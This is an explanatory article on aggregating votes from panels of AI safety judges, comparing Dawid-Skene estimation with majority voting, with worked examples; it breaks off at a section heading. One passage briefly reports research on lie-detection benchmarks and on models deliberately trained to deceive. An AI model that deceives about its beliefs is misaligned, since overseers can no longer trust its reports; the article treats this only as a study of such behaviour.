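# Combining correlated AI judges for safety labels: Dawid-Skene estimation compared with majority voting

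## AI judges, safety labels and correlated errors

An AI judge is a language model or trained classifier that assigns a label to another model's output. Evaluators use AI judges to grade benchmark answers, filter training data and decide whether a chatbot gave a harmful response to a dangerous request. Human annotators can do the same work but are slow and expensive. Since any single judge tends to get certain kinds of items wrong, many evaluators have a panel of several judges label the same items and take the majority verdict. How much this improves on a single judge depends largely on whether the judges make different mistakes.

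In the simplest set-up, a judge receives a response and instructions, then returns a score or label. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, distinguish this from giving the judge a correct answer to compare against and from asking it which of two responses is better. Safety labelling often uses the simplest set-up, with no correct answer for comparison, so the instructions must fully define harm.

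### What a safety label records

A harmfulness label usually records whether a response breaks a written policy. The safety benchmark *AILuminate* (2025), from the industry consortium MLCommons, defines acceptable and unacceptable responses in each of twelve hazard categories. A response may describe violent crimes but may not enable, encourage or endorse them. The benchmark's taxonomy "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm", and a response can break the policy while posing little risk of harm. For example, financial advice without a disclaimer is a violation even if the advice is sound.

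A safety label depends on the grading policy as much as on the response. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) ran two judges on the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with different grading instructions. The judges' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.033, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Most evaluations still reduce safety to one safe-or-unsafe verdict. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) instead asked six separate questions about each response, such as whether it refused and whether it gave warnings, and found that judges disagreed more on some questions than on others.

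Labels for truthfulness and honesty are easy to confuse. A statement is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. Suppose a chatbot writes an advertisement that falsely claims a drug has no side effects. If the chatbot lists the side effects when asked neutrally, the advertisement is untruthful and dishonest. If it consistently answers that there are none, the advertisement is untruthful but honest. A model with a false belief could also make a truthful but dishonest statement by contradicting that belief.

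Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built an honesty test on this distinction in *The MASK Benchmark*. They define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that someone accept it as true. For each item, they ask the model a question while pressuring it to lie, then ask about the same fact several times without pressure. If the answers given without pressure are consistent, they count as the model's belief. An AI judge extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares the claims. On 150 examples, the pipeline's final verdict on lying matched the one computed from manual labels 86.4% of the time.

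"Belief" here means a pattern of answers, which is a weaker basis for an honesty label than a policy document is for a harmfulness label. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses a similar definition, in which a model's default belief is whatever it consistently states in its ordinary assistant role when it has no incentive to lie. This definition is harder to apply once training has changed the model. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Even if a judge reads the transcript carefully, its honesty label can be wrong because nobody knows what the model believed.

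### How evaluators score a judge

Scoring a judge requires a reference label for each item, which evaluators treat as correct. People usually provide these labels. MLCommons had three raters label each response in the data used to train its own judges, then took the majority label.

Human annotators disagree too. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour, reports that pairs of human annotators gave the same label 88.9% of the time, and that the AI judge matched individual annotators 86.7% of the time. For *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) collected 15 human ratings per sentence for toxicity and 10 for sentiment. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.68 for toxicity and 0.86 for sentiment. Some of what evaluators count as judge error on safety labels is therefore probably error or legitimate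 disagreement in the reference labels.

If the reference labels mark 100 of 1,000 responses as harmful, the prevalence of harm is 10%. A judge that flags 80 of the 100 harmful responses has a sensitivity of 80%. If it also passes 855 of the 900 safe ones, its specificity is 95%. Its overall accuracy is then 93.5%, only 3.5 percentage points higher than the 90% accuracy of a judge that passes every response and has a sensitivity of zero.

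The probability that a flag is correct also depends on prevalence. If only 10 of the 1,000 responses were harmful, the same judge would flag 8 of them and about 50 safe ones, so most of its flags would be false alarms. Low prevalence is normal for well-trained chatbots, and *AILuminate* reserves its top grade for systems with at most 0.1% violating responses. MLCommons chose its panel to keep the rate of missed violations low and accepted a high rate of false alarms, trading specificity for sensitivity.

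Majority voting gives each item the label that most judges chose, with equal weight for every judge. If two of three judges flag a response, the panel labels it harmful. The standard argument for trusting that label assumes conditional independence, which means that once the true label is known, one judge's vote gives no further information about another's. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) write this condition as P(J₁, …, J_K | Y) = P(J₁ | Y) × … × P(J_K | Y), where Y is the true label and J₁ to J_K are the votes.

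Competent judges' votes are always related across a mix of harmful and safe responses, because the judges all tend to flag the harmful ones. The conditional independence assumption is that their votes are unrelated among responses with the same true label. Suppose two judges each miss 20 of the 100 harmful responses. Under conditional independence, they should have about 4 misses in common. If they have 15 in common, a miss by one raises the chance of a miss by the other from 20% to 75%, so their errors are correlated.

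### Why evaluators use panels

In an influential early study, Verga and colleagues replaced a single large judge, GPT-4, with a panel of three smaller language models from different developers. On three question-answering datasets, the panel agreed with human annotators better than GPT-4 did and cost less than a seventh as much. It was also less affected by the known tendency of models to favour their own outputs.

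The mathematical case for majority voting dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet proved the first jury theorem. It applies to a choice between two options, one of them correct. If each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently, then the probability that the majority is right increases with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1 (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021).

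If three judges are each 80% accurate and err independently, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. Its accuracy rises to 94.2% with five such judges and 98.0% with nine.

Even when judges err independently, the Condorcet jury theorem may not support majority voting for safety labels. The version that conditions on the true label requires each judge to be right more than half the time on harmful responses and, separately, on harmless ones. Judges with 99% specificity but only 40% sensitivity fail this requirement, although at 5% prevalence each is about 96% accurate. A majority of three such independent judges catches only 35% of harmful responses, and a majority of nine catches 27%. Adding judges therefore makes the panel worse at detecting harmful responses,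 while overall accuracy barely changes.

Correlated errors reduce the accuracy gained by majority voting. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of stock-market calls by three language models, models this loss for a three-voter majority. If each voter has accuracy p, majority accuracy falls from 3p² − 2p³ when errors are independent to p when the voters always err together. For p = 0.8, it falls from 89.6% to 80%, and a correlation of 0.4 is enough to lower it to about 82.5%, which removes roughly three-quarters of the gain. The three language models had an error correlation of 0.96, and their majority accuracy was near the bottom of its range, at 59.9% compared with the 64.9% expected if their errors were independent.

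Stock-picking is very different from safety labelling, but a correlation of 0.4 is not unusual. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges on a language-inference task.

### Agreement and correlated error

Frequent agreement between judges doesn't show that their errors are correlated, because accurate judges agree mostly when both are right. For multiple-choice questions, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This measure doesn't work with only two labels, because two judges that are both wrong about a harmful response have both called it safe. Dependence can still be measured by comparing how often both judges are wrong with how often their separate error rates predict they would be if their errors were independent.

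Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation for two models checking false claims, and the arithmetic is the same for two judges checking harmful responses. If the judges miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the harmful responses, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

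When two AI judges both miss a harmful response, they agree, so checking their disagreements won't find it. If one judge misses 10% of harmful responses, the other misses 5%, and their errors are independent, both miss 0.5%. If the first judge also misses every response the second misses, both miss 5%, ten times as many, with no change in either judge's accuracy. A correlation of 0.3 between their misses gives about 2.5%.

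The raw agreement between two judges does not determine their error correlation ρ unless their error rates are known. If two judges are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of items and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. Two judges that are each 70% accurate, with an error correlation of about 0.57, also agree on 82% of items, but both are wrong on 21%.

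Low prevalence inflates agreement further. Two judges that independently flag a random 2% of responses agree on 96% of all responses while detecting nothing. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave judges the same responses in six languages. On advice and automated-decision queries, one model's safety verdicts matched across languages 98.7% of the time, but the chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09. Chance correction accounts for low prevalence but does not separate shared competence from shared error, so a high corrected score is still not evidence of correlated errors.

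Pooling harmful and safe items before measuring error correlation can produce a correlation even when the judges' errors are independent given the true label. If 10% of items are harmful and conditionally independent judges each have 60% sensitivity and 98% specificity, their pooled errors have a correlation of about 0.24, because every judge errs more often on harmful items. A test of conditional independence must therefore measure error correlation separately among harmful items and among safe items.

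### Where shared errors might come from

Judges do not have to influence one another to make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry warns against inferring statistical independence from the absence of contact: voters who never speak may still have seen the same misleading evidence. For AI judges the usual suspects include:

- overlapping training data and similar architectures
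- distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs
- a common prompt, which passes any ambiguity in its definition of harm to every judge
- similar safety training, which may teach different models to react to the same surface cues, such as alarming words or a polite refusal
- hard items, such as a harmful answer in the form of an academic analysis
- mistakes in the reference labels, which make every judge that was actually right look wrong on the same item

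Evidence about why models share errors is mostly indirect. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture share more errors, as do more accurate models, even across companies. These are associations from a regression across existing models. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. A hidden common origin would explain this, but nobody has shown one.

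The most benign explanation for correlated errors is that some items are hard for every judge. Kohli tested this by simulating independent judges whose error rates varied with difficulty, measured by disagreement among 100 human annotators. On the main dataset, difficulty accounted for 6.8% of the panel's shortfall against fully independent voting, or 13.5% when the items were divided more finely. This is good evidence that difficulty for humans is not the main cause, but some items may be hard for language models in particular, which may just be an effect of shared training. In studies of this kind, researchers observe the correlation and infer the cause. Isolating one cause would require comparing models that differ in only one respect.

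An evaluator who has a panel's votes but no reference labels does not know the judges' error rates or which errors they share. The Dawid-Skene model, developed in 1979 for human raters, estimates the error rates from the votes alone and weights the judges accordingly. But it assumes conditional independence, meaning that the judges' errors are independent given an item's true label, and AI judges appear to violate this assumption. This raises the questions of whether Dawid-Skene still labels items more accurately than majority voting when judges share mistakes, and whether an evaluator can detect and discount that dependence without reference labels.

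## How Dawid-Skene estimates judges' error rates without an answer key

Two doctors who question the same patient can record different answers, and often nobody can check which of them was right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates from the recorded answers alone. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings*, reanalysed one of Dawid and Skene's datasets, in which five anaesthetists rated 45 patients' health before surgery on a four-point scale. The anaesthetists worked from a standard form, and one of them rated every form three times, some weeks apart.

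An evaluator needs the true labels to count each judge's mistakes, but needs the judges' error rates to work out the most probable labels. The Dawid-Skene model treats both as unknown and estimates them together by finding the combination that best fits the votes. The mathematics is the same whether the judges are doctors, crowd workers or language models.

### The likelihood

The model's parameters are a prevalence π_c for each label c and a confusion matrix for each judge. The entry θⱼ(c, v) in judge j's matrix is the probability that this judge votes v on an item whose true label is c. With only two labels, harmful and safe, each matrix is determined by the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

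If item i's true label were c, the probability of all the votes on that item would be the product of the matching matrix entries. The true label is unknown, so the model averages over the possible labels in proportion to their prevalence, and then multiplies across items:

L(π, θ) = ∏ᵢ Σ_c π_c ∏ⱼ θⱼ(c, vᵢⱼ)

Here vᵢⱼ is judge j's vote on item i. Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the prevalences and matrices that maximize L. The product over judges follows from the conditional independence assumption, under which a duplicated judge's votes count as new evidence.

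The number of unknowns grows quickly with the number of labels. With three judges and two labels, the model has seven unknowns, one prevalence and six error rates. For the anaesthetists' data, it must estimate 63 unknowns from 315 ratings. Error rates are hardest to estimate for rare labels. Pullin and colleagues estimate that about 7% of the patients belong in the fourth category, so each anaesthetist's error rates for that category are based on only about three patients. Similarly, if 1% of 1,000 responses are harmful, the estimate of each judge's sensitivity is based on about ten responses, however many safe ones the judge has labelled.

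If judges' votes are related only through the truth, the judge whose votes correlate most strongly with the others' is the most accurate. Suppose three judges label 1,000 responses, of which 200 are harmful. Judge A has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, B and C have 70% for both, and all three err independently given the true label. A's votes then correlate at 0.28 with both B's and C's, while B's and C's votes correlate at only 0.11. The model uses this pattern, together with the number of times each combination of votes occurs, to estimate the error rates.

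### Fitting the model with EM

No simple formula gives the maximum of L. Dawid and Skene used expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the error rates:

1. Start from vote shares. If two of three judges flag a response, give it a provisional probability of harm of 2/3.
2. Re-estimate the prevalence and the confusion matrices, treating the provisional probabilities as fractional counts. The new prevalence of harm is the average probability of harm across all items. A judge's new sensitivity is the sum of those probabilities over the items it flagged, divided by their sum over all items.
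3. Recompute each item's label probabilities with Bayes' rule, using the new prevalence and matrices.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

If qᵢ(c) is the current probability that item i has label c, and N is the number of items, step 2 is

π_c = (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ(c)  and  θⱼ(c, v) = Σ qᵢ(c) over items where j voted v, divided by Σᵢ qᵢ(c) over all items,

and step 3 sets qᵢ(c) proportional to π_c ∏ⱼ θⱼ(c, vᵢⱼ), rescaled so that the probabilities for each item sum to 1.

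The example of judges A, B and C shows how the procedure works and how slow it is. Suppose each combination of votes occurs among the 1,000 responses exactly as often as the true error rates predict. The first pass estimates the prevalence of harm at 33%, compared with the true 20%, and sensitivity at 53% for A and 70% for B and C. A looks like the worst judge at catching harm because the starting vote shares assign some probability of harm to every response that B or C wrongly flags.

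For responses that B and C flag but A does not, the estimated probability of harm starts at 67% and rises to 72% after the first pass. It then falls, because a higher estimated accuracy gives A's votes more weight, which moves the labels closer to the truth and raises A's estimated accuracy again. The probability drops below one half at about the ninth pass and continues towards 6.7%. An evaluator who stopped after five passes would still label these responses harmful, as majority voting does.

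Dawid and Skene described EM as "slow but sure". *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) proves that, in a simplified version of the model, the first pass gives the same labels as majority voting if every judge starts with the same assumed reliability. Differences in reliability can therefore change a label only from the second pass onwards.

### Starting values and swapped labels

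Each EM pass raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the likelihood can have several peaks, and EM may stop at a lower one. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) addresses this by choosing the starting point more carefully. Its method divides the judges into three groups, averages the votes within each group, and estimates the groups' confusion matrices from how the three averages vary together. EM then refines these estimates. The paper proves that, under the model's assumptions and some mild conditions, one round of EM from this start reaches nearly the best possible error rate. A simpler precaution is to run EM from several random starts and keep the solution with the highest likelihood.

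With human crowds, starting values seem to matter less than the fitting method. *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2017) compared 17 methods and tried setting the initial error rates from 20 items with known answers per worker. On four datasets, this changed Dawid-Skene's accuracy by about one percentage point at most. On a task with three votes per item, Dawid-Skene fitted with EM was 93.7% accurate. Two methods that also used confusion matrices but fitted them by variational approximation scored 83.9% and 64.6%, both below majority voting.

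Swapping the harmful and safe labels on every response leaves the likelihood unchanged, provided that the prevalence and the confusion matrices change to match. Statisticians call this label switching. It means that even the highest maximum of the likelihood has an equally high counterpart. For judges A, B and C, the mirror-image solution has a prevalence of 80%, with A's sensitivity and specificity at 5% and B's and C's at 30%. It fits the votes exactly as well as the true solution does.

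The votes alone cannot show which of the twin solutions is right, so the evaluator has to assume that the judges are mostly better than chance. Starting EM from vote shares builds in this assumption because the initial estimates favor the majority label. Zhang and colleagues state the assumption explicitly. In each of their three groups of workers, the average probability of giving the correct label must exceed that of giving any particular wrong one, although individual workers may be worse than chance. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) write in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that if too many annotators consistently give the wrong answer, the model "cannot separate the truth from the lies". Few AI judges are that bad overall, but the assumption concerns averages over all items with a given label, so a panel can satisfy it and still be wrong together on one type of harmful response.

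### From error rates to a weighted vote

With two labels, the final step of the Dawid-Skene model is a weighted vote. Write α for a judge's sensitivity, β for its specificity and π for the prevalence of harm. Bayes' rule says that a flag from this judge adds log(α/(1 − β)) to the log-odds of harm, and a pass adds log((1 − α)/β). The judge's weight is the difference between the two:

w = log(α/(1 − β)) − log((1 − α)/β) = log[αβ / ((1 − α)(1 − β))].

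Balasubramanian and colleagues write the full rule as a sum. The log-odds of harm are b plus the weights of all the judges that flagged the response, where

b = log(π/(1 − π)) + Σⱼ log((1 − αⱼ)/βⱼ).

The response counts as harmful if the total is above zero. If the judges err independently and these rates are correct, no other way of combining the votes makes fewer errors on average.

In the running example, A's weight is 5.9 and B's and C's are 1.7 each, using natural logarithms, and b is −6.0. If B and C flag a response and A passes it, the total is −2.6, so the response counts as safe. The same result follows from multiplying the probabilities directly:

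- harmful: 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0049
- safe: 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0684

The probability of harm is 0.0049/(0.0049 + 0.0684), or about 6.7%, although two of the three judges said harmful.

The figure is this low partly because harm is uncommon. If half of all responses were harmful, the same votes would give a probability of 22%. This matters when choosing software, because some versions of the method, including the one Zhang and colleagues analyse, assume that all labels are equally common. That assumption causes little error on balanced data, but it would overstate the probability of harm in most safety evaluations.

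Across all responses, majority voting by A, B and C is right 88.9% of the time, the weighted vote 95.3%, and judge A alone 95%. Nearly all of the weighted vote's improvement over majority voting therefore comes from identifying A as the most accurate judge, rather than from combining A with the others. An evaluator who already knew A was the most accurate could save money by running only A.

Weighting can help even when the judges are equally good, because the model also adjusts how many flags are needed to label a response harmful. In the earlier panel of nine judges with 99% specificity and 40% sensitivity, a majority vote catches only 27% of harmful responses. At 5% prevalence, the weighted vote labels a response harmful if at least two judges flag it. This catches 93% of harmful responses and wrongly flags only 0.3% of safe ones. All nine weights are equal, so the whole gain comes from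 the lower threshold, which the model sets because a flag is strong evidence of harm and a pass is weak evidence of safety. The gain depends on the judges missing different responses.

A judge's weight is positive if its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, and zero if its votes are unrelated to the truth. Passonneau and Carpenter give the example of an annotator who chooses the first category 90% of the time regardless of the item. This annotator gets a full vote under majority voting but no weight under Dawid-Skene. If sensitivity and specificity add up to less than 1, the weight is negative and the judge's flags count as evidence of safety. This is correct for a judge whose labels are reversed, for example by a bug in the code that reads its output.

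### Variants of the model

The one-coin model gives each judge a single accuracy p, which serves as both its sensitivity and its specificity. The judge's weight is then 2 log(p/(1 − p)). The model needs less data because it estimates fewer quantities, but it can't represent a judge that rarely raises false alarms and often misses harm. If it assigned each of the nine judges described above its overall accuracy of 96%, it would weight them equally and reduce to majority voting.

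Bayesian versions add a prior distribution for the prevalence and the error rates. The default prior in Pullin and colleagues' software has the same effect as about eight imaginary ratings per judge for each true label, 60% of them correct. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, part of the manual for the statistical programming language Stan, also suggests priors that favour judges who are better than chance. With flat priors, the most probable values are the same as the estimates from Dawid and Skene's EM algorithm.

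In practice, a prior is mainly useful when data are sparse. If EM estimates that a judge has never passed a harmful response, it sets that judge's sensitivity to exactly 100%. A single "safe" vote from that judge then makes the estimated probability of harm zero, however the other judges vote. A prior keeps the sensitivity estimate below 100%, and Passonneau and Carpenter add a small fraction to every count for similar reasons. A Bayesian fit also shows how uncertain the error rates are. For the anaesthetist who rated every form three times, the estimated chance of correctly rating a patient in the first category is 86%, with a 90% interval from 79% to 93%. Hierarchical versions also pull each judge's error rates towards the panel's average, which helps most for judges who have labelled few items.

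GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties) allows some items to be harder than others. In Zheng and colleagues' notation, a judge of ability q labels an item correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−dq)), where d is positive and larger for easier items. GLAD can therefore represent correlated errors that arise because some items are hard for every judge. Passonneau and Carpenter recall a similar effect among human annotators, who tended to miss the same hard-to-identify names in one corpus.

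But GLAD can represent only a limited form of shared error. As an item gets harder, d approaches zero and the probability of a correct answer approaches one half. For a judge of positive ability, the probability never falls below one half, so GLAD treats competent judges as guessing on hard items. Most competent judges may confidently pass a harmful answer written as an academic analysis, and no value of d can represent this.

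MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) is designed to handle crowd workers who don't read the items. It assumes that on each item, a worker gives the true label with probability c, the worker's competence, and otherwise "spams" by drawing a label from a personal distribution that doesn't depend on the item. With two labels, this is close to ordinary Dawid-Skene. If a spamming worker flags a share s of items, sensitivity is c + (1 − c)s and specificity is c + (1 − c)(1 − s). These add up to 1 + c, so competence equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The main difference is that c can't be negative, so MACE rules out judges who are worse than chance.

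Another extension assigns workers to communities whose members have similar confusion matrices. Grouping AI judges this way would capture similar error rates, but not whether the judges make errors on the same items. For example, two judges can each miss 20% of harmful responses without ever missing the same one. The community model still treats their votes as independent evidence. The other models here do the same once they have accounted for their own hidden quantities, such as an item's difficulty or whether a worker was spamming on it.

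### Results with human crowds

Zheng and colleagues' comparison included four datasets with categorical labels. In two of them, workers answered a yes-or-no question, either whether two product listings described the same product or whether a tweet was positive about a company. In the other two, workers chose among four options to rate a document's relevance to a topic or how adult a website's content was. The table gives the percentage of items that each method labelled correctly. For the product task, it also gives the F1 score, which combines the share of true matches that a method finds with the share of the pairs it labels as matches that are correct.

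| Task | Votes per item | Majority voting | One-coin | GLAD | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same product, accuracy | 3 | 89.7 | 92.8 | 92.2 | 93.7 |
| Same product, F1 | 3 | 59.1 | 63.6 | 60.2 | 71.6 |
| Positive tweet | 20 | 93.3 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 96.0 |
| Document relevance | 4.9 | 54.2 | 48.2 | 53.6 | 61.3 |
| Adult content | 8.4 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.5 | 36.1 |

Dawid-Skene beat majority voting by 4.0 percentage points on products, 2.7 on tweets and 7.1 on document relevance. The difference was 0.01 points on adult content. Bayesian versions with full confusion matrices mostly came within a point of Dawid-Skene, so a prior added little with this much data. Dawid-Skene was also fast, taking 1.5 seconds on the product data compared with 15 minutes for GLAD.

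The product task is the most relevant to safety labels, because only about one pair in eight was a true match. Answering "different" every time would have been 88% accurate, so majority voting's 89.7% was barely better. Dawid-Skene's advantage over majority voting is much larger on F1, at 12.5 points. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to workers having high specificity and low sensitivity, since one visible discrepancy shows that two products differ, but confirming a match means checking every feature. The one-coin model can't represent that imbalance, and it gained only 4.5 points.

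Estimating reliability can also make the labels worse. In labeling document relevance, the one-coin model was 6 points less accurate than majority voting on the same votes. Zheng and colleagues found that the model's accuracy fell as they added a fourth and fifth vote per item, and suggested that the model was sensitive to poor workers' answers.

The adult-content result is harder to interpret. The average worker agreed with the reference labels on 65% of the websites they rated, yet all ten methods tested on this dataset had accuracies between 35% and 37%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the average counts a worker with a handful of ratings as much as one with thousands. Still, the most likely explanation for such similar, low accuracies is that most votes on many websites disagreed with the reference label. The workers may have shared a mistake, or whoever made the reference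 labels may have had a different standard for adult content. Dawid-Skene can't correct either problem, because it estimates workers' reliability from how they agree with each other.

These crowds were also quite unlike a panel of AI judges. The four datasets had between 85 and 825 workers, most of whom labelled only a few items, and their accuracy varied widely. A safety panel might have three to nine judges that label every item, which gives Dawid-Skene far more votes for estimating each judge's error rates. But if the judges are all capable models of similar accuracy, there are fewer bad votes to discount, and any gain over majority voting must come mostly from judges whose sensitivity and specificity differ.

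## What can and cannot be learned from votes alone

Dawid-Skene estimation returns error rates for any set of votes, even when the judges violate its assumptions. Whether those rates can be trusted depends partly on whether they are identified, meaning that unlimited data would determine their values under the stated assumptions. If a judge's error rate is not identified, several values will fit the votes equally well no matter how many responses the panel labels.

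### Why three independent judges are enough

Two judges choosing between two labels can produce four combinations of votes. The frequencies of these combinations must sum to 1, so only three of them can vary freely. The Dawid-Skene model has five unknowns in this case (the prevalence and two error rates per judge), which means many solutions fit the data. With a third judge, there are seven free frequencies and seven unknowns.

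The solution is easiest to see if each judge is equally accurate on harmful and safe responses. Write a₁, a₂ and a₃ for the accuracies. If errors are independent, judges 1 and 2 agree with probability a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), because they are either both right or both wrong. Now rescale agreement as c = 2 × agreement − 1, which is 0 for two judges that agree half the time and 1 for two that always agree. A little algebra gives

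c₁₂ = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1),

and likewise for the other pairs. Multiplying c₁₂ by c₁₃ and dividing by c₂₃ cancels everything except judge 1's own term, so

2a₁ − 1 = √(c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃).

Judges A, B and C from the earlier example have accuracies of 95%, 70% and 70%. A agrees with B on 68% of responses and with C on 68%, while B and C agree on 58%. The rescaled agreements are 0.36, 0.36 and 0.16, and √(0.36 × 0.36/0.16) = 0.9, which gives A an accuracy of 95%. *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (2014) uses the same three equations for crowd workers and assumes that every worker's error rate is below one half. That assumption selects the positive square root and rules out the negative one, which is the solution with the labels swapped.

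*The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) points out that the formula fails if judges' accuracy differs between harmful and safe responses. It fails because the rescaled agreement is then no longer a product of one term per judge. At 5% prevalence, the earlier judges with 99% specificity and 40% sensitivity have a true accuracy of 96.05%, but the formula gives 97.8%. It therefore understates their error rate by almost half, even though their errors are independent. The full Dawid-Skene model avoids the problem by using the frequency of every combination of votes.

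The general result comes from Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, who build on a theorem by J. Kruskal about three-way tables. Suppose there are r possible true labels, each of which occurs, and three conditionally independent judges. The votes fix the prevalences and all three confusion matrices, up to swapping the labels, if

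I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2.

Here Iⱼ is the largest number such that any Iⱼ rows of judge j's confusion matrix are linearly independent. With two labels, I₁ + I₂ + I₃ must be at least 6 and each Iⱼ is at most 2, so all three must equal 2. Iⱼ equals 2 if judge j's probability of voting "harmful" differs between harmful and safe responses. Three conditionally independent judges are therefore enough if each judge's votes carry some information about the truth.

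More judges are needed if the truth has more categories than the votes. Allman and colleagues show that, except for a set of parameter values with probability zero, five judges are enough when responses can be safe, borderline or harmful but judges can only flag or pass them. With four such judges, infinitely many solutions fit even though there are 14 unknowns and 15 free frequencies, so counting unknowns is not a reliable way to tell whether there are enough judges.

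With only two judges, a second set of responses can supply the missing information. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, assumed that two medical tests have the same error rates in two populations with different prevalences. This gives six free frequencies from which to estimate six unknowns. They estimated that two tuberculosis skin tests, used in a school district and a sanatorium, missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%.

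That is an impressive match, but Hui and Walter thought independence reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, and two skin tests don't fit that description well. An evaluator could try the same method with two AI judges, on ordinary chats and on deliberate attacks, but each judge's error rates would need to be the same on both. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on the transcripts it reads, so they don't generally carry over from one AI agent to another.

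### Three copies and two independent judges

Suppose half of all responses are harmful and five judges label them. Three are exact copies of one model and are right 70% of the time. The other two, D and E, are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent of each other's and of the copies'. Each judge is as accurate on harmful responses as on safe ones. The three copies always outvote D and E, so majority voting is 70% accurate.

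Dawid-Skene does no better. When D and E both disagree with the copies, the copies are right only 2.8% of the time, but EM starts from vote shares and so gives their answer a probability of 60%. The first pass then estimates the copies' accuracy at 86% and that of D and E at 76%. Because the model treats the copies as three independent judges, the probability of their answer on these responses rises to 96%. EM soon converges on the copies' answers as the true labels. It then estimates the copies' accuracy at 100% and that of D and E at 66%, which is how often each of them agrees with the copies (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3).

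A better starting point doesn't help. If EM starts from the true accuracies, the probability it gives to the copies' answer on these disputed responses goes from 14% to 43% to 92% in the first three passes. The cause is the likelihood itself. For the solution that rates the copies as perfect, the average log-likelihood per item is

log 0.5 + 2(0.66 log 0.66 + 0.34 log 0.34) ≈ −1.98.

For the true accuracies, the average log-likelihood per response is about −2.95. Three independent judges with 70% accuracy would be unanimous on only 37% of responses, but the copies are unanimous on all of them, so a model that assumes independence gives the true accuracies a very low likelihood. The wrong solution's lead grows with more data, reaching about 980 units of log-likelihood with 1,000 responses.

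If the evaluator knows about the copies and counts them as one judge, a majority of the remaining three votes is right 93.6% of the time. D and E decide the label when they agree, and the copied model breaks ties.

Merging the copies can also make the labels worse. With the accuracies reversed, the copies are right 90% of the time and D and E 70%. Majority voting scores 90%, because it always follows the best model. An equal vote after merging scores 86.8%, because D and E can outvote that model when both are wrong.

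| | Copies 70%, D and E 90% | Copies 90%, D and E 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 70% | 90% |
| Dawid-Skene, started from vote shares | 70% | 90% |
| Equal vote, copies merged | 93.6% | 86.8% |
| Weighted vote, copies merged | 93.6% | 90% |
| Agreement between D and E | 82% | 58% |

Dawid-Skene reaches exactly the same estimates for both panels: perfect copies, and 66% for D and E. The agreement between D and E would distinguish the panels, but the fitted solution does not reproduce it. The three-judge formula does use it. With the copies merged, the rescaled agreement between the copied model and each of D and E is 0.32 in both panels. Between D and E it is 0.64 in the original panel and 0.16 in the reversed one. The copied model's accuracy follows from

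- original panel: √(0.32 × 0.32/0.64) = 0.4, so 70%
- reversed panel: √(0.32 × 0.32/0.16) = 0.8, so 90%.

The same formula gives D and E their correct accuracies. A judge with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 4.4 and one with 70% gets 1.7, so D and E together outweigh the copied model in the original panel but not in the reversed one. These weights produce the best possible labels from the votes in both cases. But the formula works only if the evaluator chooses the right three judges. Applied to two copies and D, it gives √(1 × 0.32/0.32) = 1 for the copies, which means 100% accuracy, and 66% accuracy for D. This is the same error as Dawid-Skene's.

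### Different explanations for the same votes

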